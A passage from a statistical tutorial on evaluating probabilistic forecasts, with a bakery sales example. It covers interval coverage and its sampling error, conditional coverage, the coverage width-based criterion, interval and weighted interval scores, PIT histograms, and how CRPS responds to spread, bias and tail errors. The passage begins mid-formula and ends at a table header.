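$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}.$$

With 200 forecasts, the standard error of a 95% interval's coverage is 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the bakery's 93%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 475 independent forecasts. With 14 forecasts it is 5.8 points, and a single outcome changes the coverage by 7.1 points, so the closest possible values to 95% are 92.9% and 100%.

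Some published coverage figures are calculated from only 14 forecasts. Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, modelled COVID-19 cases in Ireland in four age groups. Their data ended on 17 July 2022, and they forecast daily reported cases for the next 14 days. The 95% intervals contained 13 of the 14 outcomes for ages 25–44, 12 for ages 0–24, and 11 (78.6%) for each of the two older groups, ages 45–64 and over 65.

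If the 14 days were independent, correct intervals would contain 11 or fewer outcomes only about 3% of the time. They were not independent, because all 14 forecasts came from one origin and the model held each group's susceptibility to infection at its last estimated value. Susceptibility was still falling from its June peak, so the forecasts tended to be too high, and a forecast that is too high on day 5 for this reason is probably too high on day 6. Temfack and Wyse suggest this as a partial explanation and advise caution about coverage figures based on so few observations.

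This dependence makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula implies. If every pair of hits has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the coverage grows by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With an illustrative $\rho = 0.3$, 14 forecasts carry as much information as about three independent ones, and the standard error rises from 5.8 to 12.9 points. Pooling the four age groups doesn't give 56 independent observations either, because the groups share the same origin and probably the same cause of error. The Irish result is good evidence that the intervals were too narrow on this occasion, but weak evidence about how the model would do from other origins.

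The same problem arises in longer tests. The bakery's three-day-ahead forecasts for Thursday and Friday are both made before Wednesday, so anything unexpected on Wednesday or Thursday can affect both errors. Forecasts for different places can also fail together. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater data, computes coverage for each date as the share of locations whose interval contained the outcome. A national surge would push the outcomes in many locations outside their intervals on the same date.

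One remedy is to average the results within each group of forecasts that are likely to fail together and treat each average as one observation. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) suggests this for testing whether one model scores better than another, for example by averaging over all forecasts made on the same date. For coverage, this would mean computing one figure per forecast origin and estimating the uncertainty from how much these figures vary. This can still understate the uncertainty, because nearby origins may have related errors.

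### Marginal and conditional coverage

Marginal coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Conditional coverage is the same share within one situation, such as a season, a product or a horizon. Marginal coverage can match the nominal level even when conditional coverage misses it in every situation.

Suppose the bakery's sales have a spread of 10 loaves for most of the year and 30 in the tourist season, which lasts a quarter of the year. A forecaster who always issues the correct mean plus or minus 38 loaves covers almost 100% of days outside the tourist season and 80% of days in it. The marginal coverage is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95%. Yet in the tourist season, when the baker most needs the interval, one outcome in five falls outside it. Correct 95% intervals would extend 59 loaves either side of the mean in the tourist season and 20 in the rest of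 the year. They would average 59 loaves wide from end to end, compared with 76 for the constant interval.

In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) tested the 80% intervals of three general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, on daily bike rentals in the Washington area. Marginal coverage was close to 80%, but errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts fell below 60% in some periods.

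Coverage over a moving window like this is called rolling coverage. For a window of $\ell$ forecasts ending on day $t$, it is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{s=t-\ell+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\{l_s \le y_s \le u_s\}.$$

Plotting $c_t$ against time shows when the intervals fail. Cho and Matteson also summarize $c_t$ by its root mean squared difference from the nominal level. With 80% intervals, 100 forecasts per window and independent outcomes, even perfect intervals would show a difference of about 4 percentage points by chance. For Chronos on the bike data, one to four days ahead, the difference was 7.9 points, about twice as large.

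Correcting the marginal coverage can make the rolling coverage worse. In forecasts of the Colorado River's flow one to four steps ahead, Chronos's intervals covered 82.2% of the observed values, and their rolling coverage was typically 8.9 points from the nominal 80%. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows intervals in response to past misses, brought the marginal coverage to 80.4% but raised the typical deviation of the rolling coverage to 19.2 points.

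Coverage also varies with the forecast horizon. On the same river data, Chronos's coverage fell from 82.2% at horizons of one to four steps to 75.5% at five to eight and 70.4% at nine to sixteen. The average over all 16 horizons, about 75%, understates coverage at the short horizons and overstates it at the long ones. Coverage can also differ between series, as it did between the Irish age groups, so reporting it separately for each series is useful whenever there are enough forecasts.

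Each split leaves fewer forecasts in each group. The bakery's 200 days would include about 50 volatile ones, for which the standard error of 95% coverage is 3.1 points, twice that for all 200 days. Among 20 groups, about one is likely to look wrong by chance. Conditioning on everything known about a day would leave a single outcome, which is either inside its interval or not. Cho and Matteson therefore treat rolling coverage as a diagnostic and don't claim that it estimates coverage given all the available information.

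### Gaming coverage

A forecaster who knows nothing about bread can match the nominal 95% coverage exactly. On 19 days out of every 20, they issue the interval from minus infinity to infinity, which always contains the outcome, and on the twentieth they issue an empty interval. Their rolling coverage over any 100 days is also exactly 95%, so they would beat an expert on that diagnostic.

The mean width reveals this trick because it is infinite. But mean width can still mislead when used to compare forecasters with the right marginal coverage. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 one-step forecasts of a series whose volatility changes with its level. If the latest value is $x$, the next one is normal with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation $s = |1 + x/2|$. The central 95% interval of this true distribution covered 95.01% of outcomes with a mean width of 4.00, while a competing interval covered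 94.98% with a mean width of 3.79.

The competing interval minimizes the mean width for 95% marginal coverage. It extends $s\sqrt{2\log(7.36/s)}$ on each side of the mean, and it has zero width when the spread $s$ is 7.36 or more. A unit of width contains more probability when the spread is small, so the interval minimizes its mean width by covering more than 95% of outcomes in calm periods and less in volatile ones. It covers 98% of outcomes at a spread of 0.5 and 73% at a spread of 4.

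### The coverage width-based criterion

Some researchers combine coverage and width in one number, the coverage width-based criterion:

$$\text{CWC} = W\left(1 + \mathbf{1}\{C < \mu\}\, e^{-\eta\,(C - \mu)}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes, $C$ is the empirical coverage, $\mu$ is the nominal level and $\eta$ is a constant, often 50. Lower values are better. If coverage reaches the nominal level, the criterion equals the normalized width $W$. If 95% intervals cover only 85% of outcomes and $\eta = 50$, the exponential term is $e^5$, or about 148, and the criterion is about 149 times $W$.

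The width multiplies the rest of the criterion, so intervals of zero width score zero, the best possible value, even if they contain no outcomes. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a wind-power paper, adds a small constant to the formula to prevent this. The flaw is unlikely to matter in an ordinary comparison, because the penalty factor at zero coverage is about $4 \times 10^{20}$, and only an extremely small width could offset it. It matters more when someone trains a model to minimize the criterion, since the model can reach the minimum by shrinking its intervals to single points.

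A more practical problem is that the criterion jumps at the nominal level. With 200 forecasts and 95% intervals, the factor is 1 if 190 outcomes fall inside and 2.28 if 189 do. One outcome therefore more than doubles the criterion, although the standard error of the coverage is 1.5 points, or three outcomes. In the simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, the criterion before division by the range would be 4.00 for the true interval and 7.62 for the competing one. The competing interval comes out worse only because its coverage was 0.02 points too low. With 20 more hits among 100,000 forecasts, its criterion would be 3.79, which is better than the true interval's.

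The criterion also has no separate penalty for covering too much. Petneházi (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, applied it to 90% intervals for hourly bike rentals from two kinds of recurrent network. Every set of intervals covered between 94% and 99%, so the criterion always equalled the normalized width.

Researchers still use the criterion. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary metric, on the grounds that neither coverage nor width is enough alone. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) tested 13 metrics on 26 datasets and named it one of the two most dependable. They compared metrics by how consistently they rank datasets, reasoning that a well-calibrated model should rank similarly under all of them. That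 test is reasonable for separating good intervals from bad ones in ordinary cases, but a metric can agree with the others in those cases and still reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe.

### The interval score

The interval score avoids these problems. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, it is the width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval:

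$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l - y,\; y - u,\; 0)$$

The maximum is 0 when the outcome $y$ lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the outcome. For a 95% interval, $\alpha = 0.05$, and each loaf by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. The bakery's interval runs from 61 to 139. If 130 loaves sell, the score is the width, 78. If 145 sell, the outcome is 6 loaves above the interval and the score is 78 + 40 × 6 = 318. The table gives scores for this interval, a narrow one and a wide one.

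| 95% interval | 100 sold | 130 sold | 145 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 820 | 1,420 |
| 61 to 139 | 78 | 78 | 318 |
| 2 to 198 | 196 | 196 | 196 |

The score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the quantile losses of the two ends, and it is proper because each loss is lowest on average at the true quantile. For the baker, raising the upper end $u$ by one loaf adds 1 to the width and takes 40 off the penalty whenever sales are above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when the probability of sales above $u$ is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is correct for a central 95% interval. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and saw no obvious way to game it, as expected of a proper score.

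None of the tricks above work against the interval score. An infinite interval has an infinite score, and an interval of zero width scores 40 times its absolute error. In the tourist-season example, the constant interval averages 105, while the correct intervals, which have the same marginal coverage, average 70. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, with scores converted to this form, the true interval scored 4.8 and the narrower one 5.2. A third interval, which ignored the current value of the series and always used its long-run distribution, had 95.08% coverage and scored 7.9.

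When a forecaster issues some infinite intervals, *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over only the finite ones and also reports the fraction that are infinite. Readers need both numbers because a forecaster can improve the average by issuing infinite intervals on the days that are hardest to predict.

Misses are rare at high coverage levels but incur large penalties, so a few of them can dominate the average score. If someone types 1,300 instead of 130 in the bakery's sales records, that day's score is over 46,000, which adds about 232 to a 200-day average that would otherwise be about 93. The score for an 80% interval multiplies the size of a miss by 10 instead of 40, so it is less sensitive to such errors, but it also provides less information about the tails. A single interval score evaluates only the two quantiles at the interval's ends.

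*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), a paper on intervals for time series, describes the interval score as fitting its aims better than the coverage width-based criterion. One aim is for intervals that miss the outcome to miss it by little. Coverage counts a miss by one loaf the same as a miss by 100 loaves, and so does any criterion computed only from coverage and width.

### Many intervals at once

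To judge more of the distribution, one can average the interval score over several levels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a project called the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams in the form of a median and 11 central intervals, with nominal levels from 10% to 98%. For such forecasts Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score:

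$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the median and $K$ is the number of intervals. The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$, so each interval's term is the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends. The score is therefore twice the average quantile loss over $2K+1$ levels. As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the score approaches the CRPS, which is twice the average quantile loss over all levels.

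How closely the weighted interval score approximates the CRPS depends on the quantile levels. If the bakery's forecast is the true normal distribution, with standard deviation 20, its expected CRPS is 11.3 loaves. The expected weighted interval score is 11.4 with the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99, but 10.1 with the Hub's 23 levels, about 11% below the CRPS. The Hub's score is lower because the Hub added the levels 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99, and quantile losses are small in the tails.

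*EpiFlow* calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard for judging probabilistic forecasts of epidemics, and recent papers compute it from the same 11 intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses them and also reports the interval score for the 80% interval alone.

One advantage of the interval score over the CRPS as usually reported is that it splits into three parts: the widths, the penalties for outcomes above the intervals and the penalties for outcomes below them. Two forecasters can have the same total score, one because their intervals are too wide and the other because their intervals miss too often. Even perfect forecasts incur penalties, though, so the split needs careful interpretation. For a correct normal forecast, penalties make up 16% of the expected score for a 95% interval and 47% for a 50% interval.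 Bosse and colleagues add that a calibrated forecast can have unequal penalties on the two sides, so a large penalty for overprediction doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased.

Bracher and colleagues also recommend averaging scores separately for each horizon. Scores at long horizons are usually larger and more variable, so they can dominate an overall average.

### Coverage at every level

One can also plot empirical coverage against nominal coverage at many levels. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If empirical coverage is below nominal coverage at every level, the distributions are probably too narrow.

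Interval coverage combines misses on both sides, which can hide a bias. Suppose the bakery's forecasts have the right spread of 20 loaves but a mean of 110 instead of 100. The 95% interval still contains sales on 92% of days, but sales fall below it on 7.2% of days and above it on 0.7%, instead of 2.5% each. To detect this, Bosse and colleagues also plot quantile coverage, the share of outcomes at or below each forecast quantile.

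The values $F_t(x_t)$ from the earlier calibration check, which statisticians call the probability integral transform (PIT), contain all of this information. If the forecast is the true distribution and has no jumps, the PIT is below 0.3 exactly when the outcome is below the 0.3 quantile, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds for every level, so the values should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. The coverage of the central 95% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.025 and 0.975.

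In a histogram with ten bins, each bin should hold 10% of the outcomes. If the true spread is 20 loaves and the forecast spread is 10, each of the two outer bins holds 26%, which gives the U shape. If the forecast spread is 40, the outer bins hold 0.5% each, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. Bias makes the histogram slope, so for the forecast with a mean of 110, the lowest bin holds 22% and the highest 4%.

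Small departures from a flat histogram can easily arise by chance. With 200 independent forecasts and ten bins, each bin should hold 20 outcomes, give or take about 4. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applications, because forecasts, and so their PIT values, are often correlated. A flat histogram also doesn't guarantee calibration in each situation. The bakery forecaster whose distributions were too narrow on Saturdays and too wide on Tuesdays would still have a flat histogram overall.

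When a forecast is a set of samples, the share of samples below the outcome replaces the PIT. If the outcome and $M$ samples are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ positions in the sorted list. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest samples with probability $(M-1)/(M+1)$, which is 90.5% for 20 samples and reaches 95% only with 39. If the full range of 20 samples is issued as a 95% interval, it will cover the outcome less than 95% of the time even when the samples come from the right distribution.

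## Reading CRPS and coverage together

The software toolkit *EngressionTS* (2026), which turns forecasting networks that output single numbers into probabilistic forecasters, reports the CRPS, interval coverage and mean interval width side by side. It recommends preferring narrower intervals when coverage is at the nominal level. Often it isn't, and then the three metrics can rank forecasters differently. Interpreting them is easier if we know how much each one changes when a forecast has a particular fault, which can be calculated exactly for normal distributions.

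### A forecast with the wrong spread

Suppose the forecast is normal with standard deviation rσ, and its errors (outcome minus forecast mean) are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The forecast's spread is right if r = 1, half what it should be if r = 0.5 and twice what it should be if r = 2. Weather forecasters call r the spread-error ratio.

The expected CRPS follows from the distance formula, $\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$. The draw $X$ varies around the forecast mean with variance $r^2\sigma^2$, and the outcome $y$ varies around it independently with variance $\sigma^2$. Their difference is therefore normal with variance $(1+r^2)\sigma^2$. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has mean absolute value $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the first term is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}/\sqrt{\pi}$. The second term is $r\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, as for any normal forecast with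 spread $r\sigma$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CRPS}] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{2(1+r^2)} - r\right).$$

The bracket has its minimum value of 1 at r = 1 and equals √2 at r = 0, where the forecast is a single point. The 95% interval contains the outcome when the absolute error is smaller than 1.96rσ, so its coverage is $2\Phi(1.96r) - 1$.

The other two scores have similar formulas. With $u = 1.96r$, the expected interval score (width plus 40 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval) is $\sigma\,[2u + 80(\varphi(u) - u(1-\Phi(u)))]$. The expected log score exceeds its minimum by $\log r + 1/(2r^2) - 1/2$. The table gives the increase in log score as a difference because changing units adds a constant to the log score, so a percentage increase would depend on the units.

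| Spread ratio r | Rise in CRPS | Coverage of 95% interval | Rise in 95% interval score | Rise in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 38% | 265% | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 67% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 88% | 10% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 99.7% | 27% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 16% | 99.99% | 68% | 0.32 |

A forecaster whose 95% intervals miss a third of the outcomes has a CRPS only 8% above the best possible.

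### The flat minimum

The derivative of the bracket is $\sqrt{2}\,r/\sqrt{1+r^2} - 1$, which is zero at r = 1, and the second derivative there is 1/2, so near the minimum the CRPS rises by a fraction of about $(r-1)^2/4$. A spread that is 10% too small raises the CRPS by about 0.26% but lowers coverage from 95% to 92.2%. The interval score rises nearly eight times as fast as the CRPS, by a fraction of about $1.9(r-1)^2$.

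The CRPS changes little with the forecast's spread because it averages the quantile loss equally over all levels. Changing the spread doesn't move the median and barely moves the quantiles near it. The quantiles far from the median move more, but their losses are a small part of the average.

Because the CRPS is so flat near r = 1, it takes more data to detect intervals that are too narrow with CRPS than with coverage. Suppose someone compares a forecast with r = 0.8 to a corrected version with r = 1 on the same days, and the errors are independent. The gap in average CRPS reaches twice its standard error after about 230 days, while the coverage shortfall does so after about 40. Correcting coverage from 88% to 95% should improve the CRPS by only about 1%, so a small CRPS gain doesn't mean that the correction failed.

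It also means that a modest difference in accuracy can outweigh a serious fault in the spread. The model in *$t_0$* was 3.5% behind the leading entry on the TIME benchmark. Under the normal formula, a spread 35% too small, which gives 95% intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes, would worsen a forecaster's CRPS by about that much. So a CRPS ranking gives little information about whether the leading model's intervals are well calibrated.

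The same CRPS can come from a spread that is too small or one that is too large. If the bakery's errors have a standard deviation of 20 loaves, forecasts with spreads of 10 and 33 loaves both have an average CRPS of 12.2 loaves. The 95% intervals cover 67% of days with the smaller spread and 99.9% with the larger.

Something similar holds for a single day. In *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018) point out that, for a given error ε, the CRPS of a normal forecast is lowest when the spread is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\log 2}$, or about 1.2ε. Every higher value, up to that of a point forecast, occurs at two spreads. If the forecast mean is 100 loaves and the bakery sells 130, the best spread is 36, and spreads of 20 and 60 both score 19.9.

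Because of this, setting spreads by minimizing the CRPS separately for each past day would give miscalibrated intervals. Every outcome would lie 0.83 spreads from its forecast mean, so the 95% intervals would contain all the outcomes, and the 50% intervals, which extend 0.67 spreads from the mean, would contain none. Camporeale and colleagues therefore add a second term to their training objective that measures calibration over all days. They also train a network to predict the spread from the model's inputs, so that the spread varies smoothly.

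### Why halving the spread costs less than doubling it

In the table, doubling the correct spread raises the CRPS by 16%, exactly twice the 8% increase from halving it. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove that this ratio holds for distributions of any shape, provided the forecast differs from the true distribution only in scale.

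The proof uses the fact that a wrong forecast $F$ raises the expected CRPS by $\int (F-G)^2\,dx$, where $G$ is the true distribution. Swapping $F$ and $G$ doesn't change this integral, so a forecast spread of 40 loaves when the true spread is 20 raises the expected CRPS as much as a forecast spread of 20 when the true spread is 40. Halving the horizontal scale turns the second case into a forecast spread of 10 and a true spread of 20. The curves keep their heights but all widths halve, so the integral halves too. For the bakery, doubling the spread raises the expected CRPS by 1.83 loaves, and halving it raises it by 0.92. In general, a spread k times too large raises the expected CRPS k times as much as one k times too small.

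Bosse and colleagues describe the CRPS differently, as penalizing overconfidence and underconfidence alike, and both leniently. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an equal error. If the true spread is 20 loaves, a forecast spread of 10 raises the CRPS by 8% and a spread of 30 raises it by 5%, so the narrow forecast does worse when the errors are equal in loaves. When the errors are equal as ratios, the narrow forecast does better, because halving the true spread raises the CRPS less than doubling it. The claim that the CRPS favours overconfident forecasts holds only for the comparison by ratios.

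For the log score, the asymmetry reverses in the normal case: halving the spread worsens the expected score by 0.81, while doubling it worsens it by 0.32. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the asymmetry runs in the same direction for several other families, including the exponential and Laplace distributions, but there are exceptions, such as the inverse gamma distribution.

Buchweitz and colleagues also looked for the effect in real forecasts. They ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly deaths in US states from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by both the log score and the CRPS. The four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. One forecaster was sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS. The 50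 published teams in the M5 retail sales competition showed the same pattern. Both sets of forecasts were quantiles, which Buchweitz and colleagues had to convert into densities to compute the log score, so the log-score rankings depend somewhat on how they filled in the tails.

In another test, Buchweitz and colleagues took 30 climate models' distributions of summer maximum temperatures and removed each model's bias. When they replaced each distribution that was too wide with one that was too narrow by the same factor, the average excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. When they instead replaced each distribution that was too narrow with one that was too wide by the same factor, the average excess log score fell for all 30.

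None of this is a reason to issue narrow distributions on purpose. Suppose the baker thinks the true spread is equally likely to be 10 or 40 loaves, and will issue a single normal forecast. A spread of about 23 gives the best expected CRPS, and a spread of about 29 gives the best expected log score. Both are above 20, the geometric mean of 10 and 40, because outcomes from the wider distribution produce the largest losses and a wider forecast reduces them.

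### The tails

The CRPS is even less sensitive to errors confined to the tails. Suppose a forecaster issues the bakery's true distribution, with mean 100 and spread 20, but moves the 2.3% of probability above 140 loaves to exactly 140. Their expected CRPS is 0.002 loaves higher than the best possible 11.3. Their 95% interval, from 61 to 139, is the same as the correct one, so its coverage and interval score don't change. Their 99% interval covers 97.2% of outcomes instead of 99%, but detecting this takes a long record. The log score becomes infinite the first time the bakery sells more than 140 loaves.

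Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove a general version of this. However small a margin one chooses, some forecast with the wrong kind of tail has an expected CRPS within that margin of the true distribution's. The same holds for the weighted CRPS, including versions that count only values above a high threshold.

They also examine heavy-tailed outcomes, such as extreme rainfall, and compare a forecaster who doubles the true extreme quantiles with one who halves them. They conclude that the CRPS can't distinguish the two, since both score around 0.7. But their formula gives 0.79 for doubling and 0.68 for halving, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. The forecaster who halves the extremes therefore gets the better score, which would be a bad result for anyone building flood defences.

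### A narrow forecaster beats a calibrated one

The CRPS depends so heavily on accuracy that it can rank an overconfident forecaster above a calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters predict the bakery's sales, measured in trays of 20 loaves. Forecaster A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 tray, but A issues a spread of 0.5. Forecaster B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 trays, and B issues a spread of 1.2.

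| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 67% | 95% |
| Width of 95% interval | 1.96 | 4.70 |
| 95% interval score | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Log score | 2.23 | 1.60 |

A's CRPS is 10% lower than B's, but A does worse on everything else except width, and its narrower intervals are no advantage because they miss a third of the outcomes. According to the formula, A's halved spread raises its CRPS as much as 8% larger errors would, but B's errors are 20% larger than A's.

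Comparing interval scores at different nominal levels shows where in the distribution each forecaster is better. A has the better score for 50% intervals (2.7 against 3.1 for B), but B has the better score for 80% intervals (4.2 against 4.4 for A). So A is better near the middle of the distribution and B is better further out.

The choice of forecaster therefore depends on the decision. A baker who bakes the median forecast would be wrong by 0.80 trays on average with A and 0.96 with B. A baker who wants to run out on only 2.5% of days would bake the upper limit of the 95% interval. This works as intended with B's forecasts, but with A's the bakery would run out on 16% of days.

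A's problem is also easier to fix. If past forecasts show that A's spread is consistently half what it should be, the baker can double it, which lowers the CRPS to 0.564 and the interval score to 4.7, both better than B's. B's larger errors come from missing information or a worse model, which changing the spread can't fix.

### Right coverage, poor CRPS

The opposite case is a forecaster who always issues the distribution of past outcomes, like the climatological forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. In the bakery example, the long-run variance is 2 (measured in trays), half from changes in the daily mean and half from variation around that mean. The historical forecaster's 95% intervals are 5.54 trays wide and cover 95% of outcomes, with an interval score of 6.6. The ideal forecaster, who knows each day's mean, also covers 95% of outcomes, but with intervals 3.92 trays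 wide and an interval score of 4.7.

The historical forecaster has a CRPS of 0.798, and the ideal forecaster has a CRPS of 0.564. A forecaster who knows each day's mean and issues it as a point forecast also scores exactly 0.798, so CRPS alone cannot distinguish this forecast from the historical one. The historical forecast is calibrated but contains no information about the particular day. The point forecast has the best possible centre but no uncertainty, so its intervals have zero width and zero coverage.

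### Bias

A wrong centre can change coverage less than a wrong spread does, yet raise CRPS more. The bakery forecast whose mean was 10 loaves too high still covered 92% of outcomes, but its CRPS was 12% above the best possible, a larger rise than halving the spread would cause.

If the forecaster also widens the distribution, from a spread of 20 loaves to 22.3, coverage is exactly 95%. But sales fall below the interval on 4.6% of days and above it on 0.4%, and the CRPS is still 12% too high. Checking the coverage of individual quantiles would reveal the bias.

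Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, extend the formula for the expected CRPS to forecasts with a bias. If the bias is $b$ times σ, the standard deviation of the errors, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CRPS}] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{2+2r^2}\;e^{-b^2/(2+2r^2)} + \sqrt{\pi}\,b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2+2r^2}}\right) - r\right],$$

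where erf is the error function, $\operatorname{erf}(x) = 2\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,x) - 1$. With no bias, this is the earlier formula.

Forecasters can work out why a score has changed by separating the effects of bias, random error and spread. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, by Leutbecher and Haiden, does this for an update to the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The update made the CRPS of tropical temperature forecasts at a height of roughly 10 km several percent worse. Changes in the bias explained 86% of this, larger random errors explained 14%, and changes in the spread explained less than 0.1%. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees, but the bias itself was about as large as the random error.

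The formula also shows that tuning the spread to minimize the CRPS can make it too wide when the forecast is biased. If the bias is as large as σ, the best value of r is about 1.47, because a wider distribution partly makes up for the wrong centre. For the bakery, the spread would be 29.5 loaves instead of 20. If someone later removes the bias and keeps the spread, the 95% intervals will cover 99.6% of outcomes. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend also computing the CRPS after bias correction when developing forecasts, which avoids rewarding the extra width.

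### Splitting the mean CRPS

Instead of inferring the fault from several measures, one can split the mean CRPS into parts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, write it as

$$\text{mean CRPS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Three average CRPS values on the same outcomes are enough to compute the parts. The first is for the original forecasts. The second is for a constant forecast that uses the distribution of all the test outcomes every day. This value is the uncertainty term, which measures how hard the series is to forecast and is the same for every forecaster. The third is for recalibrated forecasts, which replace each original forecast with the distribution of outcomes that followed similar forecasts.

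Miscalibration is how much the CRPS falls when the recalibrated forecasts replace the originals. Discrimination is how much lower the CRPS of the recalibrated forecasts is than that of the constant forecast, so it measures how well the forecasts separate high-sales days from low-sales days. Discrimination differs from sharpness because a forecaster can make every distribution narrower without learning anything about which days will have high sales.

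For normal forecasts whose errors are unrelated to the forecasts themselves, Leutbecher and Haiden give simple formulas. If the long-run standard deviation of outcomes is ω, uncertainty is $\omega/\sqrt{\pi}$, discrimination is $(\omega-\sigma)/\sqrt{\pi}$, and miscalibration is whatever the expected CRPS has in excess of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. With ω = √2 trays, as in the historical example, the forecasters compare as follows:

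| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| A with its spread doubled | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| B | 0.677 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.798 |
| Historical distribution | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Point forecast of the daily mean | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.798 |

The historical distribution and the point forecast have the same CRPS, but they differ when the score is split into miscalibration and discrimination. A has a lower CRPS than B because its miscalibration is small compared with its advantage in discrimination.

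With real forecasts, the difficult step is deciding which forecasts are similar. If only identical forecasts are grouped together, nearly every forecast is in a group of its own. Its recalibrated version is then just the outcome that followed, with a CRPS of 0, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues use isotonic distributional regression, which has no bins to choose. It requires that if one forecast is higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version is at least as high at every quantile. Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this, it picks the set with the lowest mean CRPS.

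The miscalibration term depends heavily on the decomposition method. For one-day-ahead rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty term was 1.21 mm. The isotonic method gives a miscalibration of 0.34 mm. Splitting the score at each quantile or threshold gives 0.18 or 0.16 mm, and a version of Hersbach's decomposition that weather forecasters often use gives 0.08 mm. Miscalibration terms from different methods are therefore not comparable. Arnold and colleagues prefer the isotonic method partly because its terms can't be negative, whereas Hersbach's discrimination term can.

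The isotonic method fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes that it scores, so even a perfect forecaster gets a positive miscalibration term on a finite sample. A small value is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The method also has trouble with normal forecasts that have different spreads, because their distribution functions always cross and neither forecast is higher at every quantile. Arnold and colleagues handle this by cutting the distributions off far out in the tails, which changes the mean CRPS by less than 0.1%.

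They applied the split to seven ways of getting distributions from a neural network on eight standard regression datasets. MC dropout had poor calibration but high discrimination, like forecaster A. A much simpler method, which put a normal distribution with one fixed spread around every output, did surprisingly well, typically with low miscalibration and low discrimination. In the rain forecasts, the CRPS rose with the forecast horizon because discrimination fell.

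### What to check next

Few published comparisons report such a split, so readers usually have to work from the CRPS, coverage and width. The interval score, which Besher and colleagues consider more reliable than coverage, is worth adding whenever the intervals are available. Cho and Matteson note that averaging the CRPS, interval score or coverage over a whole test set can hide bad periods.

In the table below, CRPS is low or high relative to other forecasts of the same outcomes, which should include a simple baseline such as the historical distribution. Coverage counts as different from 95% only if the gap is larger than sampling error could explain. The interpretations given are the most likely ones, and some faults can occur together.

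| CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | Likely reading | What to check next |
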